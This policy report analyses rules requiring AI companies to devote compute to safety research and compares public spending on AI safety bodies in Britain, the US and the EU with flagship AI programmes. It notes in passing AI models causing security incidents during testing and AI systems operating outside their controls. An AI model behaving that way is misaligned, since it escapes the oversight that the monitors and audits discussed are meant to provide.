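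Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research, because at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users, safety research and office use as well as capability research. Subtracting 4 percent for safety and about 7 percent for free users, the upper estimate, leaves 62 percent, just below the 64 percent at which the conclusion would change. If free use cost nothing, about 69 percent would remain. The accounts therefore favour taking compute from capability research, but not conclusively, and Gan acknowledges that its true share could be below 64 percent.

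The answer may also differ between companies and years. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. A law that permanently named one source could soon be wrong for some companies it covered.

Another weak point is how customer services are valued. If value rises with the fourth root of service rather than the square root, the threshold rises to 240 percent and research should always give up the compute. If value rises with the power of three-quarters, the threshold falls to 43 percent and customers should give it up in both of the cases in the table. Gan describes the exponent as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. The size of the sacrifice matters too. If a regulator is willing to reduce the value of customers' services by more than about 30 percent, capability research becomes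 the better source of compute in the baseline, even if all its chips can later serve customers.

### Assumed risks

The probabilities of disaster in this model are assumptions or results derived from them, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an illustration and described itself as highly uncertain. The same example gives a 40 percent risk under strict safety regulation. Gan interprets that as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

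Early spending lowers a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, and a full-speed risk of 10 percent to about 5 percent. The 63.5 percent threshold stays the same, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still use the comparison between customers and research, provided they agree on how safety research works, how quickly capability responds to compute and how much customers value the service.

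Gan also assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches its final level, reasoning that an AI system still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, the threshold barely changes but the total risk can be far higher. In one such case, a rule with the same 11.5 percent limit leaves the probability of disaster above 99 percent.

### Relabelling and spillover

A company that has to give safety 25 percent of its compute can comply by relabelling projects as safety work. Most research probably mixes safety with capability, and the company knows far more about each project than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that auditors check whether companies publish the results and the code, rather than judge what the work is for.

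Relabelling capability work as safety research is less profitable if the company has to publish it. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million in compute and would earn a company $30 million if the result stayed secret. If rivals can copy the result at once, it might earn only $8 million, so the company would lose $2 million by passing the experiment off as safety research and publishing it. Publication also lets outsiders spot blatant cheating.

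If companies have to publish their safety research, they may keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their actual models. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, as long as any capability advances are still made public. A requirement to publish is poorly suited to security research and the monitoring of AI agents, because the details could help attackers.

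Even if every company were honest, safety research would still advance capability to some extent. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for safety would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Under its full minimums, that would double the effective amount of capability research.

Gan tested how much it matters if a regulator sets a constant rule before knowing how safety research works. Without spillover, the rule came within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice a fully informed regulator could have made from the same list. With spillover, it fell short by up to 5.9 points at the baseline cost to customers, if research chips could later serve them. This is because spillover reduces the delay and the loss of services, so the regulator could have set a higher safety share. Measuring spillover during a pilot would therefore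 help a regulator set the minimum.

### Wasted compute

A company that lacks the people or ideas to use a quarter of its compute for safety may fill the quota with experiments of little value. By Gan's formula, in which half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent increases learning by 62 percent. If nine-tenths needed none, the increase would be only 12 percent.

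That second case strengthens the argument for slowing capability research. The lab would learn little from extra chips but would still benefit from extra time, so the threshold rises to 116 percent and the compute should always come from capability research. A regulator who doubts that safety teams can use many more chips therefore has a reason to prefer slower capability research to a larger quota.

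The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety groups, which would help if those groups had enough skilled staff. Bengio and his co-authors proposed setting the minimum as a share of the budget, which would also let a company hire researchers instead of running more chips.

### Rivals outside the rule

A US law would not bind Chinese companies. Fist and colleagues warn that enforcing rules only in the US could put American companies at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

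The full minimums could use up that year. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would delay the end of the 18-month period by about 15 months, or about 10 months if spillover were as large as the AI Futures Project assumes. The group answers that US companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them. It also argues that racing may not protect the lead, since American companies cannot yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models. Slowing down while improving security might leave the companies further ahead.

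Taking compute from customers avoids delaying capability progress, but those customers may move to a rival that has not cut its service. Gan measures services with an index rather than in money, so the model cannot show how much revenue the lab would lose. The model also treats rivals as a fixed 12-month limit on delay, although real competitors would respond.

### Auditing the shares

An auditor would have to check how a company divides its compute and whether the work labelled as safety really is safety work. Companies do not yet keep the accounts needed for this. Anthropic, for example, plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the registration statement that Gan quotes.

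The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to have the same access as a trusted employee. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Its rules would also ban companies from training on customers' data or buying data that other companies' AI systems generated. Otherwise, a company could use the compute it sets aside for customers to improve its next model.

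Technical checks are less advanced. Fist and colleagues describe meters that record a data centre's electricity use, which tends to be higher and more tightly synchronised during training than when a model serves customers. Auditors could also rerun a small sample of a company's computing jobs to check its records. But nobody knows whether the meters would work against a company that disguised its activity. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of technical verification. It would also be hard to distinguish a safety experiment from a capability experiment with a meter, because both can involve training a model.

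A government could probably enforce a minimum share of compute for customers before it could enforce one for safety. A 70 percent minimum for customers would limit all research to 30 percent of compute. On its own, it would not protect safety work, because a company could meet the minimum by cutting safety research first.

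## How governments choose between flagship programmes and safety bodies

Governments that want companies to account for their safety spending must also choose how to divide public money between safety bodies and flagship programmes. In Britain, the United States and the European Union, the bodies that test or oversee advanced AI receive far less than national computing and growth programmes. A safety body may have been small from the start, so this gap does not in itself mean that money was diverted. The closest case to a safety cut in favour of a flagship is in Britain, where the AI Security Institute's budget fell by £9 million in 2026-27 while another part of the same department gained £150 million, mainly for AI computing and investment. The department did not say that the cut funded the increase, and five months after it published those figures, ministers promised the institute another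 £120 million.

### How Britain divides the money

In Britain, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years in a spending review. Ministers divide it between programmes, and Parliament votes on the main sums each year. The 2025 review gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) £2 billion for the government's AI plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, £240 million of this was for the AI Security Institute and up to £500 million was for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. The plan also included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the country's public computing capacity for AI research. The money covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, Highways Magazine reported.

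The institute therefore gets 12 percent of the AI plan, and Sovereign AI gets up to 25 percent. Total public spending on AI is larger, because UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Some of that may overlap with the £2 billion, because UKRI runs some programmes for DSIT.

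DSIT (2025) planned to hold the institute at £60 million a year until 2029-30, enough "to maintain current operations". The estimates that DSIT (2026) sent to Parliament in May allow a comparison with the year before:

| Research and development budget | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £69 million | £60 million | −13% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £184 million | £220 million | +20% |
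| All DSIT research and development | £13,587 million | £14,056 million | +3.5% |

UKRI has budgeted £240 million for large-scale computing in 2026-27, though not all of it is for AI. That equals the institute's planned budget for all four years.

The £9 million reduction is an absolute cut, though a third of it may only reverse a late addition, since DSIT originally planned £66 million for 2025-26. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, a flat £60 million will also buy about 6 percent less in 2029-30 than in 2026-27.

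It is much less clear that the money went to a flagship. DSIT attributed the cut to the spending review settlement. It attributed the £150.3 million increase elsewhere mainly to the AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI. Ministers made both decisions in the same review, so they could have given the institute more. But the £9 million cut equals only 6 percent of the increase, and DSIT's total capital budget, which includes research, rose by £723 million, so the computing programme could have grown without the institute's money. Ministers seem to have given the institute a low priority rather than taken its money for something else.

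Money can also move during the year. DSIT told Parliament that ministers might redeploy funds when a programme underspends. This could hurt a safety body that has trouble hiring, because the salaries budgeted for unfilled posts become an underspend, while a department can buy chips or company shares quickly. Officials need the Treasury's permission to use savings from ring-fenced budgets elsewhere. DSIT's list of these budgets included £49.8 million for Sovereign AI but nothing for the institute.

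### A narrower remit and a larger budget

The institute's remit changed before its budget did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit but did not turn the institute into a growth programme, since preventing such weapons and attacks is core safety work.

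In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Downing Street said the wider reform would make technology drive growth. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, which could help it in a dispute over money, but it shares that position with officials whose job is to increase the use of AI.

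On 24 October the government announced a further £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the spending period. If the institute spends the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. Sovereign AI received another £60 million for investment and £60 million for buying research from companies. If all this money is spent within the original four years, the institute will have 58 pence for every pound Sovereign AI has, up from 48 pence.

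The increase followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Like the AI companies that slowed down in 2026, ministers committed resources after things had gone wrong.

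The full package came to more than £700 million. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade association techUK, counts at least £415 million of this as spending on AI security. Most of that sum is for detecting biological threats and for cyber defence, which often use AI rather than guard against it. Only two items are clearly core safety work. One is the institute's £120 million. The other is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their controls (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). Together they make up less than 23 percent of the package.

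The new bodies could also compete with the institute for staff. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The agentic security unit will need people who understand how AI agents misbehave, and few places in government employ more of them than the institute. If the unit recruited 20 of them from the institute, the government's total safety staff would stay the same, but the institute would lose up to a fifth of its technical experts.

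### The Alan Turing Institute

Kyle intervened more directly at the Alan Turing Institute, a charity and Britain's national institute for AI and data science. In 2024 the previous government had raised the institute's funding to £100 million with a five-year package for work on health, the environment and sustainability as well as defence and security, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, telling the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" and to support the government's AI ambitions (Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025)).

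Kyle also threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. Staff then warned the Charity Commission in a whistleblowing complaint that the institute was at risk of collapse, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that the institute's leaders acknowledged recent months had been "challenging" for staff during "substantial" change.

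Researchers and former staff, as well as Kyle, had criticised the institute. According to an opinion article in UnHerd (2025), they said it had little impact and had failed to prepare the government for major advances in technology. The article also described the complainants as people whose own projects the institute had cut. That gives them a personal interest, but they could still be right about the danger of depending on one grant. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September 2025 and Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month, but the institute still looked set to focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025).

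The minister changed what researchers worked on without first cutting total funding. The letter is unusually direct evidence of how leaders redirect research, since company executives rarely publish such instructions. But it is weak evidence that core safety work was reduced. Most research on health or sustainability is not core safety work, whereas defence research can include testing whether an enemy could make an AI system fail. The turn to defence could have increased the institute's safety work while ending many projects that its staff valued.

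### A small American centre with growing duties

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. CAISI received the same amount in 2024 and 2025, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts other money. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, compares the $10 million with Britain's £66 million a year, which is nearly nine times as much.

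CAISI's budget was small and stayed flat. The administration had proposed a 43 percent cut at NIST, but Congress refused. The proposed cut would be hard to attribute to the Genesis Mission, the government's flagship programme for AI in science, because President Trump launched that programme in November 2025, months after the proposal.

CAISI's workload grew. In March 2026 it was looking for more AI experts as it took on new tasks (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). If it spent its entire $10 million on testing 20 models a year, it would have $500,000 for each model, roughly what OpenAI may have spent on human evaluators alone before launching GPT-4o in 2024.

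CAISI can't devote all its resources to testing. NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre. The first was the adoption of AI across the US economy, and two others were promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. Only the remaining two, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, come close to core safety work.

Officials and legislators largely agree that the centre needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from them, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give it a permanent basis in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). IFP also considers the current budget too small for the centre's tasks. None of the three blamed the shortage on a flagship programme.

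Money would not solve all of the centre's problems. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department blocked the company's two most advanced models in June 2026, but the results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, and asked it to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports were right, outside researchers lost access to new findings without any change in the centre's budget.

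### What paid for the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is meant to give scientists a shared platform of AI models, data, supercomputers and automated laboratories. The department announced $320 million in awards in December 2025 and later invited bids for another $293 million to work on problems such as nuclear energy and critical materials (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*). Most of this money came from the department's regular budget, including money for work that its Office of Science already funded, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be existing projects that have been relabelled.

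The administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year involves a much larger shift. The Department of Energy asked for $1.1 billion less for the Office of Science, a fall of 13 percent. It also asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, as FedScoop reported. The total for all the science offices barely moves in the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*:

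| | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8.24 billion | $7.14 billion | −$1.10 billion |
| Other science offices, including the new AI office | $0.02 billion | $1.24 billion | +$1.22 billion |
| Total | $8.26 billion | $8.38 billion | +$0.12 billion |

The proposed cut to the Office of Science equals about nine-tenths of the increase for the other offices. This is the clearest sign in any of these budgets of a flagship growing at another programme's expense, but it is a request, and Congress can refuse it as it refused the NIST cut. Other sciences would lose funding. Granted AI describes pressure on every programme in the Office of Science, starting with nuclear physics, to give part of its budget to Genesis. Genesis is also a main priority within the office's remaining $7.14 billion, so research unrelated to AI could shrink by more than 13 percent.

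None of this money came from CAISI. Genesis and CAISI belong to different departments, and separate congressional subcommittees draft their budgets, so cutting Genesis would not automatically give CAISI more money. The comparison still helps show priorities. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to the $100 million that Obernolte suggested would cost 7.5 percent of the sum requested for the new supercomputers.

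### The European Union's shortage of staff

The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for the most capable models. In 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU is also setting up 13 "AI factories" and up to five gigafactories, which are much larger computing centres, and the European Commission invests over €1 billion a year in AI research and innovation (data.europa.eu). In 2025 the Commission said it wanted to raise €20 billion in public and private investment for the gigafactories.

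If each member of the safety unit costs €150,000 a year, the unit's staff cost about €6 million, or 0.6 percent of yearly spending on AI research. But comparing salaries with the cost of buildings is misleading, because a gigafactory costs billions even if it is a bad idea, while 40 good inspectors might be enough for the 5 to 15 companies the EU's code of practice was drafted for.

A better test is whether the office can fill its posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had well over 100 responsibilities and more than 125 staff, and planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year. That would have brought its staff to about 160, so the later figure of just over 140 suggests that it hired fewer people than planned or lost some. Cancelling a gigafactory would not do much to fill the posts, because money alone would not produce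 people who can assess an advanced model.

Competition for leaders' attention may be more serious. The AI Office supervises the companies that build powerful models and also coordinates the plan that includes the gigafactories. Its leaders are therefore responsible for both core safety work and a high-profile project, and the project may draw more of their attention because a gigafactory opening is a scheduled event with invited guests.

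### The smallpox vaccination programme of 2003

When an agency lends its own people to an urgent national programme, budget totals can't show the effects. Health researchers studied such a case in the United States. On 13 December 2002 the government announced that it would vaccinate health workers against smallpox in case terrorists used the virus. The target was 500,000 people, according to Relias Media's *IOM: CDC never made a case for smallpox vaccine*.

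The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the programme, had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, for a panel of experts. On 17 January 2003 the panel expressed concern that the timetable was too rushed. The CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, said the agency was reviewing the advice but that the plan "needs to go forward" (PBS, 2003). Vaccinations began a week later (Institute of Medicine, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program*, 2005). The panel later recommended pausing to evaluate the programme before offering the vaccine to more groups of health workers (*IOM: Time to hit pause on smallpox vaccinations*, 2003).

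The programme largely stopped for other reasons. Fewer people volunteered after reports of heart problems among those vaccinated, and the programme had nearly ended within six months. About 40,000 health workers had received the vaccine, or 8 percent of the target.

Congress had recently added money for public health, and another Institute of Medicine committee had hoped that the increase would prepare the country for every dangerous microbe. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Smallpox Vaccination Program* recounts that committee's alarm that some of the new funds had instead been "diverted from multipurpose infrastructure building to single-agent preparedness". In the terms used for companies, this is closer to a broken promise than to an absolute cut, because a health department could have had a bigger budget than before and still lacked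 the laboratories and trained staff that the increase was supposed to buy.

In August the panel added that offering the vaccine to the general public could strain health agencies' budgets and staff, according to PBS. This was a forecast about a larger programme, not a measurement of work already lost. The campaign also left health agencies somewhat better prepared for sudden outbreaks, such as that year's monkeypox cases, so its net effect on routine public health is uncertain.

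The panel's other main criticism was that the CDC had never defined smallpox preparedness. Without a definition, nobody could tell whether 40,000 vaccinations were enough, or whether an additional nurse would do more good giving smallpox vaccine or tracing tuberculosis. Britain's new AI security bodies could have the same problem. The smallpox programme was a safety measure, but it competed with other safety measures because it targeted a specific threat and had a deadline.

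### The case for national programmes

Governments have strong reasons to back domestic computing and AI companies. In the Treasury's October announcement, Narayan argued against Britain relying entirely on technology built overseas. The events of June 2026 support this argument, because a decision in Washington could have cut off a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on Anthropic's strongest models. A country with its own computers and companies would have had an alternative, though probably a weaker one.

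The growth argument involves much larger sums than any safety budget. Koopman reported that the Treasury, citing OECD estimates, said AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth. In an economy of about £3 trillion, even the lower figure is worth £12 billion in the first year, or 200 times the institute's original yearly budget of £60 million. But that estimate covers AI as a whole, and Britain would get much of the benefit from private companies without any Sovereign AI programme. Ministers need to know how much the next £60 million of public money would add.

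National programmes can also pay for safety work directly. The extra £60 million for Sovereign AI's research purchases is partly for AI security and assurance. Public supercomputers could matter more, because university researchers who study dangerous behaviour in models rarely have access to as many chips as companies do. Publicly funded work can still depend on companies, however. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory, so it may depend heavily on two companies whose models the government also tests.

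Whether public computing helps safety research depends on who gets to use it. Managers of a national supercomputer already have to record which projects run on it and for how long. If they also published the share of hours that went to safety research and the number of safety projects they turned away, legislators could check each year whether the machine was supporting that research.
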